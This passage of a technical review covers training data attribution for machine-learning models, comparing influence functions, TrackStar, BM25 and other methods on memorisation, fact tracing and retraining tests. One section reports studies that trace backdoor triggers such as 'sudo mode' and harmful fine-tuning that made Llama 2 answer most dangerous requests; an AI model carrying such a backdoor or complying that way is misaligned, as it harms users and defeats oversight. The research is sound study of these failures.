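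Dai and Gifford did not measure the effect of removing several similar artists at once. The 2024 version lists this as a limitation, and the 2026 study is explicitly about single units. Its groups of digits were random, so they don't test the removal of a redundant group either. The study gives strong evidence that the effects of single units shrink, but redundancy is still a conjectured explanation.

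If the conjecture is right, language models should show the same decay, because redundancy is a property of the data. But *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the work, calls this an open question. Some text may be less redundant than images, since a date or telephone number can appear in only one passage, while the features of a face recur in thousands of photographs.

The two fields also measure different things. The counterfactual radius reflects a change in the finished image, whereas an influence score reflects a change in probability, which may not change the answer.

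### Memorised text and near-duplicates

Removing one sequence may change little even when a model repeats a memorised passage word for word. If the passage occurs in many training sequences, the output does not depend on any single one of them.

Grosse and colleagues used famous quotations to check whether influence functions could detect memorisation. They chose six queries that an AI assistant could complete from memory and scanned unfiltered training data for each. The exact passage always scored highest, but for the opening of *Anna Karenina* even that score was very low. A plausible reason is that removing one copy of such a famous sentence leaves many others, though the researchers don't report how many copies the corpus held.

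The researchers also looked for copying in the assistant's ordinary answers, using the word-filtered search, whose bias towards shared wording helps find copies. Apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorisation, they found no clear case of the model copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They could not rule out subtler forms of memorisation.

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a model's performance on a text depends on having trained on that text. As Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, explain, Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023. It compares many models trained on random subsets of the data:

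memorisation of *x* = average loss on *x* without *x* in training − average loss on *x* with *x* in training.

This is the text's influence on itself, or self-influence. The same comparison can measure how much any other training text affects the loss on *x*.

Meeus and colleagues tested how near-duplicates affect this measure. They further trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions and answers. Their dataset had 1,000 unique records and 100 records that each came in five versions: the original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced at random. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the 1,500 records.

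| Average for each kind of record | Unique | With near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates cut a record's self-influence to about a third but made the model's answers about five times as close to the true ones. A model that had not seen one version of a record had still seen, on average, two of the other four, so it could often reproduce most of the answer. Self-influence was therefore lowest for the records that the models had memorised best.

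The researchers found the same pattern without creating any duplicates. They measured influence among 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and looked for images with no dominant influence. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical image influenced it by 0.6681. Comparing the largest influences on an image can therefore reveal redundancy that self-influence alone would not.

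Removing duplicates from a corpus should make the model less likely to repeat a passage, but if Dai and Gifford's conjecture is right, it would also make the remaining copy more influential. In the duplicate test, unique records were harder to extract but had much higher self-influence, which fits this prediction.

### When one source can matter a great deal

A single sequence can have a large effect if the model learned something from it that it could not have learned from any other. In the one-parameter model, removing the only sequence moves θ from 0.5 to 0. With three sequences, removing one moves θ by only 0.08. Corpus size matters here only if the other sequences also affect θ.

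Removing one sequence is more likely to have a large effect when the dataset is small. Each training set in the GPT-Neo experiment had only about 750 records, and removing one of the unique records raised the loss on it by an average of 1.41. Although influence declines on average at larger scales, a large model can still produce a rare output that depends on one source. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which image generators trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training pictures at a rate of around one in a million.

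The influence formula can represent such a case despite its factor of 1/*N*. If only one of *N* sequences constrains a direction, the average curvature in that direction is also proportional to 1/*N*. Dividing by the curvature then cancels the factor. For the lone sequence in the one-parameter model, with its penalty scaled in the same way, the curvature is 2/*N* and the gradient is 0.5, so the score is

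(1/*N*) × 0.5/(2/*N*) = 0.25,

whatever the value of *N*. The actual change on removal is 0.5, so the estimate is too low but of the right order.

Damping can hide this effect. With a million sequences, the curvature is 0.000002. Adding damping of 0.001 reduces the score from 0.25 to about 0.0005, but the real effect of leaving the sequence out is unchanged. A low damped score is therefore weaker evidence that removing a sequence would change little when the sequence is the only source of its content than when that content is common.

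The effect of removing a source also depends on what counts as one. If a newspaper article reporting a fact appears on a hundred websites, removing one copy from the training data may change nothing, while removing all of them may keep the model from learning the fact. When influence is scored for each 512-token sequence, the copies count as a hundred sources, but someone deciding whether to credit the newspaper would probably count them as one.

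### What a short list of examples can represent

When influence is spread over thousands of sequences, the top ten account for only a small part of it. A list of ten can still be useful if it represents the kinds of text that mattered. Picking the highest-scoring sequences is a poor way to make such a list, because they may all repeat the same content. If 60 of the hundred most influential texts repeat one biography, 30 are quiz questions and 10 are speeches, the top five could all be copies of the biography.

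Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a way to score a list as a whole. They try to reconstruct the query's gradient as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The selection relevance score is

10 log₁₀(squared length of the query's gradient / squared reconstruction error),

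averaged over queries before the logarithm is taken. It is measured in decibels. A score of 0 is no better than using a gradient of zero, and a positive score means that the examples capture some of the query's gradient. Repeating the same example doesn't help, because it adds no new direction.

One study fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on instruction data, then chose examples from a pool of 86,600 to explain 1,000 outputs. Lists of ten chosen for the largest influence, positive or negative, scored about −22 or −23 decibels with both gradient-based methods tested. Random lists scored −2.6, and lists of the *least* influential examples scored −0.1. Lists chosen by BM25 scored 22.

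The poor result for influential examples may partly result from how the score is calculated. Suppose a list has one example, whose gradient is perpendicular to the query's and therefore useless for reconstructing it. If its gradient is ten times as long as the query's, the score is about −20 decibels. If it is a tenth as long, the score is almost 0. The weights must add up to 1, so the long gradient cannot be scaled down. The score therefore penalises outliers with large gradients, which often top influence rankings, but it also makes examples with almost no gradient look better than they are. Schoenegger and Roth offer a different explanation, that removing the least influential examples is least likely to change the model's original prediction.

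The score was tested by taking one further training step on each list and measuring whether the model became more likely to repeat its original output. The correlation between the score and this effect was only 0.09 across all lists, but 0.58 among lists that scored above 0. The score therefore ranks lists above 0 more reliably than it ranks the rest.

To reduce repetition, Schoenegger and Roth start with the hundred highest-ranked examples and choose a few that resemble as many of the others as possible. They measure coverage by

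*F*(*S*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(*i*, *j*),

where *i* runs over the candidates and *j* over the selected list *S*. Each candidate counts only through the selected example most like it, so a second copy of the biography would add almost nothing, while the first quiz question would cover 30 texts. An adjustable weight balances coverage against the original ranking.

Adding coverage improved the scores of the gradient-based rankings by a few decibels but left them far below those of random lists. For BM25, weighting relevance and coverage equally raised the score from 22 to 30, while using coverage alone lowered it to 15.5. Coverage therefore helps most when the candidates are already relevant. The experiment used only the gradients of a small set of parameters added for fine-tuning, and it did not test whether people understood the model better after reading the lists.

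A representative list also needs to show how much text each example stands for. In the invented case, a reader who saw one biography, one quiz question and one speech might weight them equally, although there were six times as many copies of the biography as speeches. Showing the number of similar texts and their combined influence would correct this, provided the combined influence came from a group estimate rather than the sum of the individual scores.

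## Do high scores find the sequences that taught the answer?

Fact tracing tests an attribution method on queries whose supporting text is already known. The method ranks the training data for a query about a fact, such as a person's birthplace, and researchers check how high it ranks the passages that state that fact.

Results were unfavorable to gradient-based methods from the start. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5 in 2022 on templated facts it did not already know, and found that BM25 retrieved the supporting examples better than TracIn or embedding search did.

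Those early tests were also fairly easy, because each query had only about 300 distractors. Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on a test of that size and then on 19.6 million sentences. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting passage, averaged over all queries. If that passage ranks 1st, 2nd and 10th for three queries, the value is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. TRAK's value was 0.401 in the small test and 0.001 in the large one.

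### Searching for passages that state a fact

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts, each written as a sentence for the model to complete. They searched two collections with BM25, an embedding model called Gecko, and TrackStar. One was the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, which state each fact in an average of 2.5 sentences. The other was C4, the pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. C4 has no labels, so another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check, this judge had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

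| Method | Wikipedia: facts with a supporting sentence in the top 10 | Wikipedia: tail-patch gain | C4: facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | C4: tail-patch gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar found supporting text for about half of the facts, which is well below both search methods but far above chance. A random ranking of the Wikipedia sentences would put a supporting one in the top ten for about one query in 800,000.

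### The tail-patch test

The gains in the table come from the single-step test that Chang and colleagues also used to check TrackStar's corrections. After pretraining, they train the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, using the same settings, and call this a tail-patch step. The gain is the resulting change in the correct answer's probability, averaged over the ten highest-ranked passages for each query and then over all queries.

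The methods rank in the opposite order by this measure. Passages from TrackStar raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as passages from BM25 in both collections. They also raised it more than the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact, which raised it by 0.52%.

The tail-patch test is biased in TrackStar's favour. TrackStar scores a passage by its gradient at the end of training, and a tail-patch step moves the model along the same gradient. If the model learned a fact from a passage early on and has little more to learn from it, the passage will score low on both. The result is therefore good evidence that TrackStar predicts how a passage would affect the finished model, but much weaker evidence that it finds the passages the model learned from.

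The gains also can't be compared with the influence scores in nats from earlier sections. A tail-patch step trains on one passage alone, whereas in pretraining that passage would have shared the step with the rest of its batch. One more copy in the corpus would presumably produce a gain much smaller than 2.11%.

### Why support and influence come apart

A language model can become more likely to give an answer without learning the fact behind it. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. The top passage from C4 is instead about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian human rights. The model has probably learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage is about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. It doesn't mention Disney, but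 it gives an example of a place named after a person with a similar name.

Chang and colleagues sorted the top ten passages for each query by content. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Such passages could make the model more likely to produce the answer whatever the question.

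Some passages support an answer through a step of reasoning. The top result for the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. A reader could guess Dutch from that, but a strict judge marks the result as a miss.

Other results are noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can score highly by accumulating many weak similarities, because the gradient covers the whole passage. For a query that the model answered with "English", one highly ranked passage repeats a notice that "this entry is only available in English".

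The model got 1,592 of the queries wrong, and for 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer. Often that answer was acceptable but differed from the one in the dataset. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, the model called him an actor, and the top passage describes him as both. Most of the other passages matched only part of the query or the answer, which suggests the model was guessing from names and associations.

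The gap between support and influence narrowed as TrackStar got better at finding supporting sentences, which happened with larger models and with more training. But the gap was still wide for the largest model, the one shown in the table.

### Filtering out a property and searching for it

A passage that states a fact is only a presumed source, since the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this presumption by training GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then training others on the same data minus every sentence they could find with a certain property. They kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered as a group for these queries, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

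Four of the properties were grammatical:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars";
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself";
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?";
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore".

Filtering worked well for most of these. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on "anymore" and similar words fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. It worked less well for "there", which the models learned easily and which the filter may not have removed completely.

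Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers took relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland and removed the sentences that mention both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed sentences that mention only that entity. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. On Wikipedia text, the full model had learned about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus. The model trained on the filtered text failed on only 261 of those 660.

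The other 400 or so must have had some other basis. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have guessed from what it knew about the entities. In a multiple-choice test, removing sentences also helps by weakening the wrong options. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to pick it as the capital of the Czech Republic, which leaves Prague as the top choice.

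The researchers scored 5 million sampled sentences with K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, a plain comparison of gradients. They ranked each sentence *z* by

influence of *z* on the correct sentence − influence of *z* on the incorrect sentence.

Subtracting removes most of what the two sentences share, such as their topic. The table shows the best result among the three methods on the models trained on the most data.

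| Property | Share of the top 10 that had the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

BM25's perfect score for reflexives comes from the subtraction. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so BM25 retrieves sentences containing "himself", which are the ones the filter removed. The same subtraction lowers BM25's score on facts. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only "France" counts, so BM25 can't distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France. When the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better on facts.

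Outside a test like this one, there is no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results to the subtraction for facts, "there" and questions, but not for reflexives or words that need a negative.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts with K-FAC close behind, and GradSim was usually the weakest. The researchers trained each model only once and used only GPT-2-style models, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

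### What else was in the top ten

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the grammatical property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help, because its pronoun also has to agree with "boy". As the training data grew, related sentences like this became more common in the top ten for reflexives, and sentences with actual reflexives made up a smaller share.

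Sindlinger and colleagues checked the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for factual queries on the Wikipedia model. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. A query about Paris and France would mostly retrieve sentences that mention only one of them. A small share of the retrieved sentences expressed the right relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany.

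These figures depend partly on how common each kind of sentence is. Sentences that mention one entity far outnumber those that mention both, so they could still be more common near the top of the ranking even if sentences with both tended to score slightly higher. With 5 million other sentences in the ranking, even 19% is far more than chance would usually give.

The results also depend on the scoring. Of the top ten, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers rescaled every gradient to the same length, so a single mention in a very short text counts as much as an entire long text. They think this explains the fragments. Rescaling had helped Chang and colleagues keep long, irrelevant passages out of their results, so it seems to replace that noise with short fragments.

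### Invented facts with a known source

Teaching a model invented facts removes much of the doubt about where it learned the answer. Yu and colleagues' experiments with such facts form a benchmark called CATT, built on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

One task teaches functions that always return the same value. The function names and return values are new tokens, which the model had never seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents of about 140 words on each function in seven genres, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. The query, "The output of f2(67) is", uses a phrase and an input range that no document contains. The other task teaches rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, a rule might send a suitcase to Birch if it has a red strap, whatever its other properties.

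The researchers varied the number of documents about each fact, *N*, from 1 to 50. They measured the share of a fact's *N* documents that a method ranked in the top *N*. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02.

As *N* rose from 1 to 50 on the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. No other gradient-based method rose above 0.35 at any *N*. On the sorting task, none exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because each function's name appears almost only in its own documents.

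They then added one distractor for every document, written exactly like the query but about another function. TRAK's recall fell to zero at every *N*, and EK-FAC's also dropped.

As *N* rises, redundancy increases but each document also gets fewer passes, because every model trained for about the same number of steps. Each document got 200 passes when there was one per fact and 4 when there were 50. The models also hadn't learned everything equally well. On the sorting task with three documents per fact, they answered 69% of the queries correctly when guessing would give 50%, and a method can hardly trace a rule that the model hasn't learned. Incomplete learning can't explain poor attribution on the function task without distractors when there were five or more documents per fact, because accuracy there was 100%.

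The version of TrackStar in these tests also lacked two of its usual corrections, including the one that reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. Its low recall here may therefore be weak evidence about the full method.

### Confident tokens and diluted scores

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to using the ordinary training loss in the calculation and averaging scores over a whole document.

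Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the next token in a training document. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*. Its gradient is

∇(−log *p*) = −∇*p*/*p*.

The odds of the token are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the loss is the negative logarithm of the odds instead, the gradient is

∇(−log *p* + log(1 − *p*)) = −∇*p*/*p* − ∇*p*/(1 − *p*) = −∇*p*/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is only 1 − *p* times as large. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.80 for one with a probability of 0.20. Cross-entropy therefore gives the less predictable token 80 times as much weight relative to its log-odds gradient. If the model has learned that f2 returns v2, it predicts v2 with confidence, so cross-entropy nearly removes that token from the score.

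This may also explain why recall falls with more documents per fact. After 200 passes over one document, the model can predict almost every word of it, so the factor shrinks every token's contribution. After 4 passes over each of 50 differently worded documents, the model has learned the fact they share but not the rest of their wording, so the factor mainly shrinks the contributions of the tokens that state the fact.

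Averaging causes a separate problem, which Yu and colleagues call dilution. In an invented example, 3 of a document's 250 tokens state the fact and score 1 each, while the others have random scores, typically 0.2 above or below zero. The three tokens add 3 to the total, but the random scores shift it by about 3 either way, so many unrelated documents will score just as highly. If only the ten highest tokens count, this document stands out, with a score of about 6.2 compared with about 4.3, give or take 0.4, for an unrelated one.

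The proposed repair combines the two changes. It takes gradients of the log-odds and counts only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Yu and colleagues show the effect of each change for plain gradient comparison on one model, which had distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all the datasets, the combination raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for plain gradient comparison. In one document from the sorting task, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the objects, while log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome. With log-odds, the document rose from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

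Choosing how many tokens to keep would be harder outside the benchmark, without known answers to guide the choice. Even within the benchmark, the sorting task needed more tokens than the function task. All the queries also had one-token answers.

Yu and colleagues also tested the repair on the fact-tracing benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, using log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for plain gradient comparison. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction.

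The factor of 1 − *p* belongs in the score if the aim is to estimate the effect of one more copy, because models train on cross-entropy and another document about f2 would change little once the model is sure of the answer. A log-odds score is therefore closer to a measure of what a model that was still unsure would learn from the document, and no longer estimates the effect of one copy in nats. This is plausibly why it does better when researchers remove many supporting documents at once, since the retrained model is then unsure again.

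### Failed retrieval or indirect help

Sentences that don't mention both halves of a fact may still have helped teach it to the model. So if only a quarter of a method's top ten sentences mention both halves, the method hasn't necessarily failed to find the source. The researchers may have defined a source too narrowly.

Some evidence supports this reply for models trained on natural text. TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than sentences that state the fact did. In the grammar study by Dai and colleagues, removing influential sentences that lacked a construction made models clearly worse at it. Sindlinger and colleagues also scored sentences more strictly than they filtered them. For rarer entities, they removed sentences that mention only one of the two entities, but counted such a sentence as a miss when it appeared in the top ten.

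But they did not retrain a model without the single mentions that K-FAC ranked highly, so nobody knows whether those sentences helped the model learn the particular fact. A sentence about France could make "France" more likely as the answer to every question about a country. It would then have some influence on the query about Paris without having taught the model where Paris is.

The reply fails for most of the errors on CATT. A model can't learn what one function returns from a document about another. Yu and colleagues also found the right documents using the same gradients after changing the loss and the averaging, so the gradients contained the information but the standard calculation obscured it.

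Distractors are a less clear case. Each distractor ends in the same value as the function whose document it is paired with, so "The output of g2(31) is v2" trains the model to produce v2 after almost the same words as the query. It doesn't state the fact, but it could still make the answer more likely. Models trained with distractors were less accurate overall, which suggests that the distractors did more harm than good. Still, the high ranks TRAK gave some of them may be partly correct, and recall would count those ranks as errors.

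### Whether the methods agree

None of these tests covers ordinary queries, where nobody knows which training sequences taught the answer. Researchers can compare the rankings from different methods for any query, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, including maths, code and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random documents.

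They measured agreement in three ways:

- whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another;
- whether they rank the documents in a similar order for a given query;
- whether the scores from one method predict which of two random documents the other ranks higher.

Methods from the same family usually treated the same documents as similar, though their rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low, and the rankings from gradient methods and embedding search were almost uncorrelated. Random guessing would make pairwise predictions 50% accurate. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for predictions between word-based and embedding methods. The pattern varied little between models.

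Rankings from plain gradient comparison and from a version corrected for curvature had almost no correlation on average, yet each method predicted the results of the other's pairwise comparisons well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents even when their full rankings differ. They suggest this is why quite different methods often do equally well in practical tests.

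Another explanation seems more likely. Kendall's τ, a common measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a perfectly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. For a single score, the expected accuracy is roughly

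(1 + |τ|)/2.

An accuracy of 75% thus requires a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5 for a typical query. If the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably rank documents in a similar order for some queries and in roughly the opposite order for others. That disagreement would be more serious than it appears from the pairwise figures, because one method would score a document as helpful where the other scored it as harmful.

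Random documents also show little about the top of a ranking over millions, where a highly influential sequence would be. To see what drove the differences, Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbours of selected documents under four of the methods. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a stock instruction, such as one telling the model to adopt a persona. Gradient and embedding methods more often matched documents by the kind of task or response. They sometimes matched refusals of unsafe requests with statements of a model's knowledge cut-off date, which have little in common except that neither solves a task.

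The low agreement between families matters for any search that uses a method that needs little compute to shorten the list before computing gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did in their word-filtered search.

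## Do the scores predict what changing the training data does?

An influence score predicts how a model's output would change if its training data changed, usually without anyone retraining the model to check. To test the prediction, researchers change the data, retrain the model and compare its new output with the prediction. The results range from close agreement to none, depending on how much data they change, how many times they retrain and what kind of model they use.

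### The noise in a single retraining

Random starting values and data order make the effect of a single sequence hard to detect. Suppose a completion's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across training runs, and leaving out one sequence lowers its average by 0.001 nats. To estimate that shift with a standard error of 0.0005 nats, half its size, researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the sequence and 80,000 without it.

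Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran into this problem with a 25-million-parameter image classifier they trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. For each of two test images, they left out the 50 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for two more passes over the data. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was below 0.15. When they gave the original model the same extra training without leaving anything out, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

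Noise doesn't explain all their results. In one experiment, they trained a small network on measurements of iris flowers. They removed both sources of randomness by using all the data at every step and retraining from the finished parameters, and they computed the curvature exactly. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 still reduced the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 with a 2,600-parameter network but 0.22 with a 50-layer one.

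Training without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the correlation for the 2,600-parameter network from 0.87 to 0.35, although some deeper networks did better without it on a set of colour photographs. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments, including the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

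### Comparing many runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as drawing one model at random from those the dataset could produce. Removing an example changes the distribution of those models, and attribution should predict that change rather than the output of one retrained model.

One test of whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing the training data used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Researchers removed single training examples and retrained the network, using different random starting values and data orders. With one run for each removal, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of runs, the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 0.9, even though the differences between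 the means were tiny. A near-zero correlation from single runs is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method.

On this account, an influence function estimates how to shift a collection of trained models. If we train many models on the full dataset and move each one's parameters by the amount the formula gives for removing *z*, the shifted collection should resemble the models from many runs without *z*. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove versions of this result without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Their main proof still assumes that training settles into a local minimum, which large language models generally don't reach.

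Changing the training data can also change how much a model's output varies between runs. In a small regression problem, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. The researchers also ranked random subsets of training data by their effect on the average output and by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their subsets for the concrete network and 11% for a digit classifier, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. A sequence could make an answer more consistent between runs without making it more probable on average, and an ordinary influence score would not show this.

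### The linear datamodeling score

Removing a large random part of the data produces bigger changes than removing one example, so fewer runs are needed to measure them. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses this approach. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train on each one several times and average the output on a query. They predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the items in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs:

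LDS = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)],

where *m* is the number of subsets and *d* is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual ranks, if there are no ties.

Suppose four sequences, A, B, C and D, have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The outputs below are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual average log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | 1 | −0.80 | 2 |
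| A and C | 0.5 | 2 | −0.70 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 3 | −1.00 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 4 | −1.50 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The top two ranks could be wrong because the model learns some of the same things from A and B, and adding their individual scores can't account for that overlap. Quirke and colleagues used this kind of test to compare methods on GPT-2.

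Multiplying all four scores by 100 would leave the LDS at 0.8, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that scores based on K-FAC can correlate well with actual changes while being wrong by a large factor. They had to rescale EK-FAC's predictions before the predicted distributions looked reasonable. To find the factor without retraining, they multiplied training gradients by the exact curvature and then by the approximate inverse, which should return the original gradients.

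The warning applies to the small effects on the 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues also used correlations to compare EK-FAC with the PBRF, the model's response to fitting one more copy of a sequence while staying close to its current state. Those correlations are better evidence for the ranking of sequences than for the size of an effect, such as 0.1 nats.

### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

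Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mostly answered no to the question in their title, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They checked whether the training example ranked highest for a query belonged to the expected category.

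They ran three kinds of test. In the first, they mixed harmful and harmless examples and looked for the harmful ones behind a harmful answer. In the second, they looked for training examples of the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or type of calculation. In the third, they looked for examples containing the same backdoor trigger as the query, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model misbehave. The gradient-based methods were a plain gradient comparison, LiSSA, and DataInf, which quickly approximates the inverse curvature. RepSim compares the model's internal activations instead. The table shows how often each method's top result on Llama 2 was in the right category.

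| Test | Gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical transformations | 14–39% | 100% |
| Types of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| Backdoors with five triggers | 26–42.6% | 100% |

The second row is especially strong evidence against the scores, because the harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group. Fine-tuning on the mixed data raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0.24% to about 90%, while harmless data alone barely changed it. Picking one of the 250 examples at random would find a harmful one 8% of the time, so a rate of 0.1% is worse than chance. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have ranked at the top for nearly every query.

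RepSim was less successful beyond its top result. When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, only 51% of its top 20 results were harmful on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral. Sharing a category also doesn't show that an example had an effect. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results than the gradient-based methods' selections on the emotion and grammar datasets, but all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

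They propose three causes. One is that the inverse curvature adds almost nothing. With LoRA, they argue, the Hessian has low rank, so (*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹ is close to *I*/λ and the score reduces to a plain gradient comparison. The nearly identical results from LiSSA and plain gradients are consistent with this. But low rank alone doesn't justify the approximation, which works only where the curvature is well below the damping λ. If the curvature in one direction is 100 and λ is 0.1, the correct multiplier there is about 0.01, while *I*/λ gives 10. LiSSA also behaves like a more heavily damped method when it stops early, so its results don't show whether a better inverse would help.

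Another proposed cause is that fine-tuning may not have converged, which would make the gradients unreliable. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods did fluctuate during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning each moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data made it answer dangerous requests. This doesn't refute the influence formula, which multiplies the movement by the query's gradient. Two movements of equal length can therefore have very different scores if they point in different directions.

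### Changing the target, the curvature or the group

One defence of influence functions is that leave-one-out retraining is the wrong target. If they estimate the PBRF or an average over many runs, they can be accurate and still match a single noisy retraining poorly. This defence applies to Basu and colleagues' ImageNet results but not to the search for harmful examples, which didn't depend on measuring the effect of a single removal.

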